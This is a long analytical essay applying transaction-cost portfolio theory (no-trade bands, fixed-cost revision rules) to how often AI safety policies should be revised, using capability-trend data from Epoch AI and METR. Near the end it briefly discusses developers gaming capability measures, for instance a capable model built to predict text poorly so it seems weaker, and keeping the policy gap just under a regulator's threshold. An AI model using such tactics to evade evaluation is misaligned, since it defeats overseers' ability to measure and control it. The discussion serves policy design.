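A small deviation from the target barely changes an investor's welfare. In Merton's model, an investor whose share of stocks is a distance $d$ from the target loses the equivalent of $\gamma\sigma^2d^2/2$ of their wealth per year. This loss grows with the square of the distance, while the cost of trading back grows only in proportion to it. Economists call the loss second-order and the cost first-order.

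Suppose an investor has $1 million, a risk aversion of 3 and too much of the money in stocks. The stocks have a volatility of 16% a year and sell for 1% less than they cost to buy, a difference called the bid-ask spread.

| Distance from target | Harm per year | Cost of selling back to target | Years until the sale pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $4 | $100 | 26 |
| 5 points | $96 | $500 | 5.2 |
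| 10 points | $384 | $1,000 | 2.6 |
| 20 points | $1,536 | $2,000 | 1.3 |

The investor would need 26 years to recover the cost of correcting a one-point deviation. Price changes would almost certainly move the share again long before then, possibly back to the target at no cost.

A second reason to wait is that the gain from trading may disappear. Delgado, Dumas and Puopolo (2011), in *Hysteresis Bands and Transaction Costs*, studied an investor choosing between two riskless accounts, one paying a fixed rate and the other a rate that fluctuates around it. Switching to the better account always costs money, but the difference in rates may disappear before the investor has earned that money back. The investor should therefore stay in the current account while the difference is within a certain range, which the economists call the hysteresis band. Hysteresis means dependence on the past, and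 within the band two investors facing identical rates can rightly hold different accounts because they started in different ones.

### How economists proved it

Michael Magill and George Constantinides added trading costs to Merton's model in 1976. They concluded that the investor should trade only when price changes push the portfolio outside a region around Merton's target. This no-trade region, as economists now call it, is the counterpart of the inaction band for policies. Magill and Constantinides did not prove the result rigorously, and *Asymptotic Analysis for Optimal Investment in Finite Time with Transaction Costs* (2011) describes their analysis as heuristic, though it gave the right picture of the best strategy.

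In 1986 Constantinides found an approximate solution by assuming that the investor spends a fixed fraction of their bank balance, and used it to estimate that trading costs matter very little. The investor's welfare "is insensitive to deviations from the optimal portfolio proportions", Constantinides wrote in a passage quoted in *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs* (2013). Investors respond to high costs by trading much less, and lose little by it. Constantinides calculated that to avoid trading costs, they would give up only about 0.1 percentage points of yearly return for each percentage point charged on a trade.

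Mark Davis and Andrew Norman gave the first rigorous treatment in *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (1990). They assumed that every trade costs a fixed percentage of its value. They showed that the investor does nothing while the fraction of wealth held in stocks stays between two limits, and at either limit trades just enough to stay within them. On a graph of bank balance against stock holdings, this no-trade region is a wedge, because each fraction corresponds to a straight line from the origin.

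The hard part was finding the edges of the wedge, because the equation for the investor's welfare inside it depends on where it ends. Davis and Norman therefore had to solve for the welfare and the edges together. Their algorithm starts with a guess at one edge, works across to find the other, and calculates the trading cost for which those two edges would be right. If this differs from the actual cost, it adjusts the guess and tries again. Their full solution covered only some combinations of risk aversion, returns and volatility, according to *Optimal Consumption and Investment under Transaction Costs* (2016).

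Shreve and Soner (1994), in *Optimal Investment and Consumption with Transaction Costs*, removed most of those restrictions. They still assumed constant returns and volatility, but otherwise required only that the investor's best achievable welfare be finite. In an appendix, Shreve showed for a range of attitudes to risk that the loss from trading costs is proportional to the cost raised to the power 2/3. Making trades a thousand times cheaper reduces the loss only a hundredfold, so even costs too small to notice on any one trade can justify not trading much of the time.

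In some of these models, the no-trade region was lopsided, and the target could even fall outside it. Gerhold, Guasoni and colleagues (2011), in *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium*, traced this to earlier researchers' use of the same price to value stocks at both edges of the region. The region is exactly symmetric for a long-term investor who instead uses the buying price when deciding whether to buy and the selling price when deciding whether to sell.

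### How wide the band should be

In a narrow band, prices keep pushing the portfolio into the edges and the investor trades often. A wide band allows the portfolio to stray further. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, show how the width follows from balancing these two losses. Let $h$ be the half-width, the distance from the target to either edge, and let $\lambda$ be the cost per dollar traded. The harm from straying is proportional to $h^2$. The amount of trading needed to stay inside the band is proportional to $1/h$. The total loss is then

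$$C_1h^2 + \frac{C_2\lambda}{h},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives $h^3 = C_2\lambda/(2C_1)$, so the best half-width grows with the cube root of the cost. A cost eight times larger only doubles the band.

Gerhold and colleagues worked out the constants. For a target share $w$, risk aversion $\gamma$ and a small bid-ask spread $\varepsilon$, the half-width is approximately

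$$h = \left(\frac{3}{4\gamma}\,w^2(1-w)^2\,\varepsilon\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a target of 60%, a risk aversion of 3 and a spread of 1%, this is

$$h = \left(\frac{3}{12}\times 0.36\times 0.16\times 0.01\right)^{1/3} = (0.000144)^{1/3} \approx 0.052.$$

The investor should therefore do nothing while the share of stocks is between about 54.8% and 65.2%. If the spread were an eighth as large, at 0.125%, the half-width would still be 2.6 percentage points. The approximation is best for small costs. In an example that Gerhold and colleagues plotted, their edges stayed very close to those of Davis and Norman for spreads below 1% and began to diverge at larger spreads.

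The band is widest for a portfolio split evenly between stocks and the bank, where price changes move the stock share most. It shrinks to nothing at 0% or 100% stocks, because a portfolio with only one asset can't drift. A more risk-averse investor with the same target needs a narrower band, since deviating from it does them more harm.

Volatility doesn't appear in the formula because, for a given target, its two effects on the width of the band cancel exactly. Higher volatility makes the share move away from its target faster, which favors a wider band, but it also makes each point of deviation riskier for the investor, which favors a narrower one. This cancellation is peculiar to portfolios and may not hold in a model of policy.

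The formulas also imply that the investor loses little. If the investor in the example has $1 million and volatility is 16%, they would trade about $14,000 of assets a year. The total loss would be equivalent to about $105 a year, with about $70 from trading costs and $35 from being off target.

Choosing the wrong width doesn't cost much either. If $x$ is the actual half-width divided by the best one, the total loss is

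$$\frac{x^2}{3} + \frac{2}{3x}$$

times its minimum. A band twice as wide as it should be raises the loss by 67%, to about $175 a year, and a band half as wide raises it by 42%, to about $150. An investor who is unsure of the right width therefore loses more by doubling it than by halving it, though both mistakes are cheap here.

### When waiting is expensive

Investors lose little by not trading in these examples because the target share of stocks is constant and price changes are the only reason to trade. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues compared this with a market in which the expected return on stocks varies over time, so the best share to hold changes too. The no-trade region was still wide, but trading costs did much more harm because they kept the investor from buying when expected returns were high and selling when they were low.

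Delgado and colleagues found that when expected returns fluctuated around an average, the typical time between buying and selling was about a tenth as long as in Constantinides's calculation. Their investor, like Constantinides's, still tolerated deviations much larger than the trading costs.

Borrowing to buy stocks has a similar effect. Gerhold and colleagues found that when the target stock allocation is above 100%, the loss from trading costs rises quickly even though the best band gets wider, because the investor has to keep adjusting a very volatile position. A wide band can therefore mean that trading and waiting are both expensive, so it doesn't show that waiting is harmless.

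### How the shape of the cost changes the strategy

When the cost of trading is proportional to the amount traded, the investor trades only back to the nearest edge of the band. Each further dollar traded costs the same but brings less benefit as the portfolio gets closer to the target. At the edge, the benefit of trading one more dollar equals its cost, so the investor stops there. The investor therefore makes many tiny trades while the portfolio is near an edge and none at other times.

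A fixed fee per trade makes tiny trades wasteful, so the investor waits for a large deviation and then trades all the way back to the target. If there is also a proportional cost, the best reset point, where the portfolio ends up after a trade, lies between the target and the edge of the range in which the investor doesn't trade. Economists call these strategies S-s rules, after the two levels in the original inventory problem. A shop that pays a fixed delivery charge lets its stock fall to a low level $s$, then orders enough to bring it up to a high level $S$. Economists have used the same idea to explain why companies change their prices rarely and by a lot at a time, since reprinting a menu costs the same whether the prices on it rise by 1% or 10%.

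Fixed fees can justify surprisingly wide bands. The number of trades is now proportional to $1/h^2$, because a randomly moving portfolio takes about four times as long to travel twice as far. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues show that the best half-width therefore grows with the fourth root of the fee, so a fee has to be sixteen times larger to double the band. Working out the constants for a single stock holding gives

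$$h = \left(\frac{12}{\gamma}\,w^2(1-w)^2 f\right)^{1/4},$$

where $f$ is the fee as a fraction of the investor's wealth. With a 60% target and a risk aversion of 3, a $1 fee justifies a half-width of 8.2 points for someone with $5,000. For someone with $1 million, the fee is only a millionth of their wealth, yet the half-width is still 2.2 points. Lo, Mamaysky and Wang (2004), in *Asset prices and trading volume under fixed transactions costs*, likewise found that small fixed costs could create large no-trade regions.

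Quadratic costs, which grow with the square of the trade's size, remove the band, because a very small trade costs almost nothing and the investor has no reason to wait. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, solved a problem of this kind for an investor who can partly predict returns. In their solution, the investor closes part of the gap in each period. If the investor closed a quarter of an eight-point gap each month, the gap would be 6 points after one month, 4.5 after two and 3.4 after three.

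Gârleanu and Pedersen's investor also aims for a weighted average of the portfolio that is best now and the portfolios the investor expects to be best later. If the best share of stocks is 70% today but will probably fall to 60%, the investor aims for a share in between, because buying enough to reach 70% would mean paying to sell again soon afterward.

Some trading costs favor rebalancing on a calendar over waiting until the portfolio drifts outside a band. Lai and Lim describe a 1990 result by Darrell Duffie and Tong-sheng Sun, who added a charge, such as a management fee, that is proportional to the whole portfolio and due at every transaction. With this charge, the investor does best to trade at regular intervals.

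### Bands and calendars in practice

NBIM's staff compared the two approaches in their 2012 note, using monthly returns on stocks and bonds from three regions between 1970 and 2011. All the portfolios began with 60% in stocks. Under the band rules, the investor traded back to the target after any of six regional holdings had been too far from its target for two months in a row, so brief swings did not trigger trades.

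| Rule | Return per year | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rebalance | 9.15% | 11.1% | 0.83 |
| Every month | 9.61% | 10.2% | 0.94 |
| Every quarter | 9.72% | 10.2% | 0.95 |
| Every year | 9.89% | 10.2% | 0.97 |
| 1-point band | 9.73% | 10.2% | 0.96 |
| 2-point band | 9.84% | 10.2% | 0.97 |

Rebalancing at all made much more difference than the choice of rule. The 2-point band did better than monthly or quarterly trading, but no better than trading once a year. These figures are better evidence for trading infrequently than for using bands, since an investor can trade infrequently with either bands or a fixed schedule. They also come from a single historical period, and the extra return from rebalancing depended on how stocks and bonds performed in those years.

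In a companion note on the Norwegian fund's record, NBIM staff found that the fund's band rule had produced higher returns, and more return per unit of risk, than fixed quarterly rebalancing would have. This evidence is weak because the fund had fully rebalanced only twice between 2001 and early 2012, in 2003 and 2009.

In *Government Pension Fund Global* (2012), a letter of advice to the finance ministry, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, recommended a band of 3 percentage points on either side of the fund's 60% target for stocks. If the share of stocks closed outside 57–63% on any day, the fund would return to 60% at the end of that quarter. The bank preferred a band to rebalancing purely by calendar because it would require fewer trades, but acknowledged that historical data could not reliably establish the right width. The theory would predict this, because the loss changes so little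 with the width that market fluctuations hide the difference.

Norges Bank also argued that its 3-point band would cost less than the existing rules, even though the fund would rebalance slightly more often, because each trade would be smaller and move market prices less. The bank was describing a cost that rises faster than the size of the trade, whereas in the model with proportional costs, trading more often always costs more. It also wanted rebalancing to become routine instead of a rare event with major consequences for the fund.

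NBIM's *No-Trade Band Rebalancing Rules* (2018) quantifies the trade-off using 1,000 artificial 50-year histories, which it creates by shuffling monthly American stock and bond returns from 1973 to 2017 in twelve-month blocks. It compares bands of 1 to 6 points around a 70% target with monthly rebalancing.

Monthly rebalancing cost about 0.04% of the portfolio a year. Letting the allocation drift within a 6-point band cut this by roughly 60%, and most of the saving came from the first few points of width. But wider bands also made returns differ more from those of the target portfolio. The typical yearly difference, called tracking error, rose from 0.18% with a 1-point band to 0.49% with a 6-point band. Because stocks usually outperform bonds, wider bands also raised the average share of stocks, to 71.2% with the 6-point band. An investor who tolerates equal deviations on both sides can therefore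 take more risk than intended.

The staff also varied how far the investor traded back once the portfolio left a 4-point band. Trading back only to the band's edge, rather than all the way to the target, cut trading from about 3% to 1.5% of the portfolio a year but raised tracking error from 0.36% to 0.50%. Which is better depends on how much the investor minds being off target.

These results allow a rough check on the formula. NBIM estimated a spread of about 0.6% for global stocks in the calm markets of 2015 and 2016. With that spread, a 60% target and a risk aversion of 3, the formula gives a half-width of 4.4 points, somewhat wider than Norges Bank's 3. The bank's concern about large trades would justify a narrower band. By the same formulas, using 3 points instead of 4.4 would raise the total loss by only about 13%, or a thousandth of a percent of the portfolio per year.

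### What the result assumes

The no-trade result holds for many kinds of investor. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) extends the cube-root rule to investors whose attitude to risk is separate from their preference for spending now or later. Gerhold and colleagues showed that the long-term strategy is nearly optimal even for investors with a horizon of a few years. But the argument depends on five assumptions about the problem itself.

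1. The investor can observe the gap. A brokerage account shows the current share of stocks at any moment, at no cost. Nobody can look up a policy gap in the same way.

2. The investor knows how the target behaves. It can stay constant or move at random, as long as the investor knows the odds of each movement. Real investors have to estimate this, and NBIM's staff point to a large body of research in which expected returns vary over time.

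3. Losses rise smoothly and equally on both sides of the target. If harm instead grew in direct proportion to the distance, there would still be a band, but its width would grow with the square root of the cost. For small costs it would be much narrower. A sudden, severe loss beyond some point, such as a lender seizing the portfolio, would be a reason to keep the edge of the band well short of that point.

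4. The investor can reverse a trade. Someone who sells too early can buy the stocks back, at the price of another trade. The harm from waiting is also limited to a slightly worse return for a while. The model has no place for a deviation that does permanent damage before the investor reacts.

5. The target doesn't react to what the investor does. This is a fair assumption for someone with $1 million, but less so for the Norwegian fund, whose trades can move prices. It also fails for investors as a group, because they can't all sell stocks at once without someone to buy them. The companies that put off preparing for the AI Act because they expected a delay were reacting to the rule-maker in a way that share prices don't react to a small investor.

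## How wide the band should be when capabilities move fast

A policy-maker's problem is most like the investor's when each trade has a fixed fee, because board approval takes about as much effort for a footnote as for a rewrite. A similar model for AI policy requires estimates of how fast the best policy changes, how much harm an outdated policy does, and how much effort a revision takes. Nobody has measured any of these, but the model can still show how much the best band width rises or falls when one of them changes.

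### A model of the policy gap

Suppose the policy gap $g$ is zero just after a revision and then moves at random, with no trend. Let $s$ now stand for its volatility, the typical size of its movement over a year. A gap does harm at a rate of $kg^2$ per year, whether the policy is too lax or too strict. Each revision costs $F$. The policy-maker can always see the gap and revises when it reaches $b$ or $-b$.

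On average, the gap takes $b^2/s^2$ years to reach an edge of the band. The policy-maker therefore makes $s^2/b^2$ revisions a year, which cost $Fs^2/b^2$.

Between revisions, the gap spends more time near zero than near the edges, since every revision sends it back to the middle. The share of time it spends at each size falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at the edges. The average of $g^2$ is then $b^2/6$, so the average cost per year is

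$$\frac{Fs^2}{b^2} + \frac{kb^2}{6}.$$

A wider band reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best half-width,

$$b = \left(\frac{6Fs^2}{k}\right)^{1/4}.$$

At this width, revisions and outdated rules cost the same amount, and together they cost $s\sqrt{2Fk/3}$ a year.

No feasible rule does better than a band under these assumptions. Dai and Yao (2011), in *Optimal Control of Brownian Inventory Models with Convex Holding Cost*, proved this for a randomly fluctuating inventory where each adjustment has a fixed cost and each further step away from the ideal level does at least as much harm as the last. Their rule generally needs four numbers: a trigger and a reset point on each side. *Optimal Control of Brownian Inventory Models with Convex Inventory Cost* (2011) covers the case where later costs count for less than earlier ones. It also cites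 a proof by Plehn-Dujowich that three numbers are enough when adjustments in both directions have the same fixed cost and no other cost. The policy model meets this condition, so it uses two triggers and one reset point.

Suppose we measure the gap in units of its typical yearly movement, so that $s = 1$, and costs in units of the harm a one-unit gap does in a year, so that $k = 1$. If a revision costs $F = 1/6$, as much as the harm a one-unit gap does in two months, the best half-width is 1. The policy-maker then revises once a year on average, at a total cost of 1/3 a year.

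| Case | Half-width | Average time between revisions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 | 12 months | 0.33 |
| Revisions cost 16 times as much | 2 | 4 years | 1.33 |
| Gaps do 16 times as much harm | 0.5 | 3 months | 1.33 |
| Volatility doubles | 1.41 | 6 months | 0.67 |

In the last row, doubling the volatility widens the band by 41%, but the gap reaches the wider edge in half the time, so the policy-maker has to revise twice as often. Someone who cites the theory to defend leaving a policy unchanged through rapid progress has confused the width of the band with the time it takes to cross it.

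Volatility canceled out of the formula for portfolios because it also made each point of deviation riskier for the investor. It doesn't cancel here because $k$ doesn't depend on volatility. If faster change made a given gap more dangerous, for instance because companies deployed new models before anyone understood them, the band would widen less. If volatility doubled and each gap did four times the harm, the band would stay at 1 and revisions would come every three months.

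The model predicts irregular intervals between revisions even when the policy-maker follows the rule perfectly, with a standard deviation equal to 82% of the average interval. For the eight intervals between versions of Anthropic's RSP, the figure is about 110%, but eight intervals are too few to conclude much from the difference. The sizes of Anthropic's revisions fit the model less well. In the model, every revision moves the policy by exactly $b$, but Anthropic has issued one version to change a footnote and another to replace the whole text. A company with a high fixed cost would have saved the footnote change for a later version, so either Anthropic's fixed cost is low or it considered the change urgent.

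### Delay

In the model, a revision takes effect as soon as the gap reaches the edge of the band. In practice, people have to draft it and get it approved, and the evidence moves in the meantime. If this takes $d$ years, the movement adds $s^2d$ to the average squared gap, and so $ks^2d$ to the yearly cost. Changing the band's width can't reduce this amount.

In the example, an eight-month delay, as with the Digital Omnibus, would add 0.67 to a yearly cost of 0.33, tripling it. A one-month delay would add 0.08. Policymakers who take most of a year to change a rule would therefore gain more from faster drafting than from any improvement in deciding when to start.

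### Bands compared with calendars

A fixed calendar is simpler than a band. The policy-maker revises every $T$ years, whatever the evidence has done in between. Since the average squared gap grows by $s^2$ each year after a revision, the yearly cost is

$$\frac{F}{T} + \frac{ks^2T}{2}.$$

The best interval is $\sqrt{2F/k}/s$, which in the example is 0.58 years, or about seven months. The cost is then 0.58 a year, 1.73 times the cost of the best band. This ratio is the same for any values of $F$, $k$ and $s$.

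Revising on a calendar schedule requires 1.73 times as many revisions as using the band and still allows 1.73 times as much harm from outdated rules. Some scheduled revisions occur when the gap is small, while some large gaps remain uncorrected until the next scheduled date.

The comparison assumes that the policy-maker can see the gap without any effort. In the example, the band reduces the yearly loss by 0.24, about as much as one and a half revisions add. If watching the gap added more than that, revising by the calendar would be better. AI developers already test their models for other reasons, so part of the watching takes little extra work. But a test only measures what a model can do, and somebody still has to work out what the policy should be given the result.

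### Setting policy ahead of the trend

AI capabilities mostly move in one direction, so part of the movement in the best policy may be predictable. Suppose the gap grows by a steady $m$ per year, with no random movement. A policy-maker who waits $T$ years between revisions should set each new policy ahead of today's evidence by $mT/2$, half the movement expected before the next revision. The policy is then slightly too strict for the first half of the cycle and slightly too lax for the second.

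The average squared gap is $m^2T^2/12$, so the yearly cost is

$$\frac{F}{T} + \frac{km^2T^2}{12},$$

and the best interval is

$$T = \left(\frac{6F}{km^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $F = 1/6$, $k = 1$ and $m = 1$, this gives one revision a year, a lead of half a unit, and a yearly cost of 0.25. Doubling the drift shortens the interval by 37%, to about seven and a half months, and makes each revision 26% larger.

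A policy-maker who matches each revision to today's evidence is out of date the next day. Their best schedule is to revise every seven and a half months, for a total loss of 0.40 a year. They lose 59% more and revise 59% more often than a policy-maker who looks ahead, as Gârleanu and Pedersen's investor does. If being too lax does more harm than being too strict, each revision should aim at a point more than halfway to the next one.

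Drafting time also adds to the lead. If a revision takes eight months to adopt and then has to last a year, its drafters should aim at the conditions they expect fourteen months after they begin, halfway through that year.

Some policies already include forward-looking provisions. Anthropic's AI research threshold, for example, covers what the company expects as well as what it observes. But Anthropic gave up a head start written into its policy when it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level in advance.

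When drift is steady, a band and a calendar produce the same revision dates, because the policy-maker can calculate when the gap will reach the edge of the band. They differ when the drift changes. Suppose a policy-maker plans for a drift of 1 and the drift doubles without their noticing. If they keep to the calendar, the gap grows to 1.5 by the end of each year instead of 0.5, and the yearly cost rises to 0.75. If they revise whenever the gap reaches 0.5, they revise every six months at a yearly cost of 0.42, compared with 0.40 under the best possible rule for the new drift. A band therefore protects the policy-maker against a wrong forecast of the pace of progress, as long as they can see the gap.

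### The price of a wrong width

With random movement and a fixed cost per revision, a band $x$ times as wide as the best one costs

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + \frac{1}{x^2}\right)$$

times the minimum. A band 20% too wide costs only 7% more. A band twice as wide as it should be costs 2.1 times as much, and so does one half as wide. The investor who paid in proportion to each trade got off more lightly.

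Policy-makers are more likely to misjudge the costs than to miscalculate the width. The fourth root helps them here.

| Error | Resulting error in width | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revision cost wrong by a factor of 2 | 19% | 6% |
| Revision cost wrong by a factor of 10 | 78% | 74% |
| Volatility wrong by a factor of 2 | 41% | 25% |
| Volatility wrong by a factor of 4 | 100% | 113% |

The width errors in the table are for overestimates, but underestimates by the same factor raise the total cost equally. An error in $k$ matters as much as an error in $F$. No developer publishes what its revisions cost, but an estimate within a factor of two would be good enough. For AI policy, the larger problem is $k$, which depends on the probability of disasters that have never happened. Reasonable people could differ about it by a factor of a thousand, and setting the band with a value that far off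 would result in about sixteen times the minimum cost.

When drift dominates, the investor's formula also applies to errors in timing policy revisions. Waiting twice as long as the best interval increases the total loss by 67%, while revising twice as often as necessary increases it by 42%, so it is slightly better to revise too often than too rarely.

### How fast capabilities are moving

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests of AI models into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The record on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. The record rises unevenly, with OpenAI's o1 adding 6 points in December 2024 and GPT-5 Pro adding 0.3 points in October 2025.

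Epoch AI fitted the trend to record-setting models released up to June 2026. The extended line reaches 168 on November 12, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.05 for a new record on that date. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and Epoch AI reported six days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. These models were about five months ahead of the trend but just inside the range.

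The November scores are weak evidence of a further acceleration, partly because Epoch AI's estimates for the same model can shift over time. Its September data put the original GPT-4 at 126. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data and also puts the current record at 174, lists GPT-4 at 122. That four-point difference is equal to most of the gap between the trend and the new record.

Another measure, pretraining loss, suggests a much sharper change. Developers train a model to predict text before they train it for particular tasks, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use this measure to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards.

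In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR. The data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

People disagree about whether this pace will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In the policy model, a one-time catch-up like this is a jump in the best policy, which a single revision can deal with. A lasting acceleration is a rise in drift and calls for shorter intervals from then on. Telling the two apart may take another year of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out text sample was small and that the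 philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

The ECI didn't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better text prediction doesn't always produce a matching rise in test scores.

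Developers do not all speed up at the same time. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), broke the ECI down by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. EconoTimes (2026), in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, reported a similar estimate from METR, which thought AI assistance probably explained much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. If Anthropic had based its revision schedule on the industry's record, it would have started revising more often about a year before its own models sped up.

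### Why none of these figures sets the width

Drift in the policy model is how far the best policy moves, which a capability index doesn't measure. The gap between the current policy and the best one depends on whether the drafters planned for the models' new abilities, so a two-point gain on the index can open a large gap while a 14-point gain opens none.

Pretraining loss is an even less direct sign of a policy gap. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company that used loss to decide when to revise its safety policy would have seen little reason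 to revise it while reasoning models were arriving.

Even if we could forecast the loss perfectly, we would not know what a model could do at each level. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. No index contains information about $k$ either. To learn about $k$, we would need to estimate how much harm a model with a given score could do under a policy that was too lax by a given amount.

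Trends are sometimes easier to measure than levels. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A policy-maker may therefore know better how often to revise a threshold than where to set it.

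Ratios avoid some of the problem with units. If the drift of the best policy rose in proportion to one of these measures, we could use the drift formula to work out how much to shorten the interval between revisions without knowing $F$ or $k$. The table applies this to a policy that its drafters had rightly been revising once a year.

| Measure | Increase in pace | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 7.8 months |
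| ECI record, reasoning models against non-reasoning ones | 2.3 times | 6.8 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | 7.1 times | 3.2 months |

Proportionality is a guess, and the choice of measure changes the answer by more than a factor of two. Still, all three results are shorter than a year. Someone who wants to keep an annual schedule has to argue either that the best policy has not started changing faster as the models have, or that annual revision was too frequent before.

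Epoch AI's table also gives a rough idea of how much of the movement a policy-maker could have foreseen. It lists thirteen record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. Subtracting the trend from the steps between them leaves a volatility of about 4 points over a year, some of which is error in the scores. If the policy is revised every $T$ years and set each time for the level expected half a cycle ahead, a drift of $m$ points a year adds $m^2T^2/12$ to the average squared gap, and a volatility of $s$ adds $s^2T/2$. With $m = 14$ and $s = 4$, these two terms are equal when $T$ is about six months.

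If the best policy moved in step with the index, most of the harm under a policy revised once a year would come from the predictable trend, while surprises would cause most of it if revisions came every few months. Legislatures can't act quickly, so they would gain most from writing rules that account for the expected trend. A developer that can change its policy within weeks would gain more from watching for surprises.

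### Which parts of the analogy survive

The theory of rebalancing assumes that the investor can see the gap, knows how the target moves, and can undo mistakes. It also assumes that losses rise smoothly on both sides of the target and that the target doesn't react. AI policy-makers can't count on any of this. If the target moves in unfamiliar ways or losses don't rise smoothly, usually only the width of the band has to change. If the gap is hidden, the policy-maker has to use the band differently. Irreversible harm and strategic behavior are more serious because they can remove the reason for having a band at all.

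A policy-maker has less reason than an investor to wait for a gap to close by itself, because AI capabilities rarely go backward, while market prices sometimes return to where they were. This difference may have little effect on how wide the band should be. Delgado and colleagues found that when trading costs are small, the width depends only on volatility and cost, not on how quickly the gap tends to close. Steady drift matters more, but the policy-maker can respond to it by setting policy ahead of current capabilities and revising more often.

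Models also arrive in separate releases, so the best policy can jump. A jump may push the gap well past the edge of the band before anyone can act, and the average harm is then greater than $kb^2/6$. The policy-maker should still ignore small jumps and revise after large ones. If nearly every new model caused a jump larger than the band, this rule would mean revising after nearly every release.

If harm grew in proportion to the gap instead of its square, small gaps would matter more relative to large ones. The average size of the gap is $b/3$, so with harm of $k|g|$ per year, the best half-width is $(6Fs^2/k)^{1/3}$. The band remains, but its width grows with the cube root of the revision cost instead of the fourth root.

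If a catastrophe would begin suddenly once the gap passed some point, the policy-maker can still use a band, but its width is limited. Suppose that point is a gap of 1 in the units of the example, and a revision takes eight months. The gap typically moves by 0.82 in that time, so the policy-maker would have to begin revising at a gap of 0.18 to leave that much room. Even then, the gap would pass the danger point before the revision took effect about one time in three. A policy-maker whose revisions take this long can therefore ignore only very small gaps.

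Very high stakes have a similar effect. If outdated rules did 10,000 times as much harm as in the example, the best band would be a tenth as wide and the policy-maker would revise about every four days. The theorem would still hold, but a band that narrow wouldn't justify inertia in any ordinary sense. A proof that some band is optimal therefore can't show that leaving a policy alone for a year is reasonable.

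**Seeing the gap.** An investor can check a portfolio at any time, but a policy-maker has to pay for a review and then gets only a rough estimate of the gap. These estimates may also be getting rougher. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. This strengthens the case for scheduled reviews over continuous monitoring. The band still applies, because a policy-maker who has paid for a review and found only a small gap still saves money by leaving the text alone.

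A policy-maker can undo a mistaken revision by revising again. The extra revision and any trust lost by reversing course raise $F$, which widens the band. But revising the policy may not stop harm caused by waiting.

In the model, the harm ends as soon as the policy-maker closes the gap. But if a policy is too lax on the day a developer publishes an AI model's weights, which anyone can then download and run, no later revision can recall them. The same is true of hiring tools launched before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. In such cases, a revision made when the gap reaches the edge of the band comes too late to prevent most of the harm. The policy-maker has to forecast the gap and act before the release that would make the harm permanent. Waiting still saves one revision cost, but the loss can be far larger than any the investor faces.

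AI developers read the rules that apply to them and can respond to a regulator's band, whereas share prices don't respond to a small investor's. Suppose a regulator says it will ignore gaps smaller than $b$, and a developer can influence the gap through what it builds. The developer could keep the gap just below $b$ indefinitely. The average squared gap would then be close to $b^2$, six times what it is when the gap moves at random. In the example, the yearly cost would be 1 instead of 1/3, even though the regulator never revised the policy. Narrowing the band would keep reducing that cost, all the way down to a width of zero.

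Critics of proposals to limit pretraining loss expect companies to manipulate the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasizes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Lorica explains that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more of their progress from that stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. If companies can manipulate a measure, a band around it allows a larger gap than its width suggests, because the true gap can grow while the measured gap stays the same. The problem is worse when a developer writes its own policy, because it then influences the gap, measures it and decides whether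 it is large enough to matter.

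## How strong the evidence should be before a revision

The band model assumes that the policy-maker can see the policy gap. In practice, they have to estimate it from tests of AI models, trials with human participants and incident reports, all of which contain errors. A test can overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data, or understate it if the testers don't know how to get the best performance from the model. A policy-maker who takes every result at face value will sometimes revise a policy to close a gap that doesn't exist.

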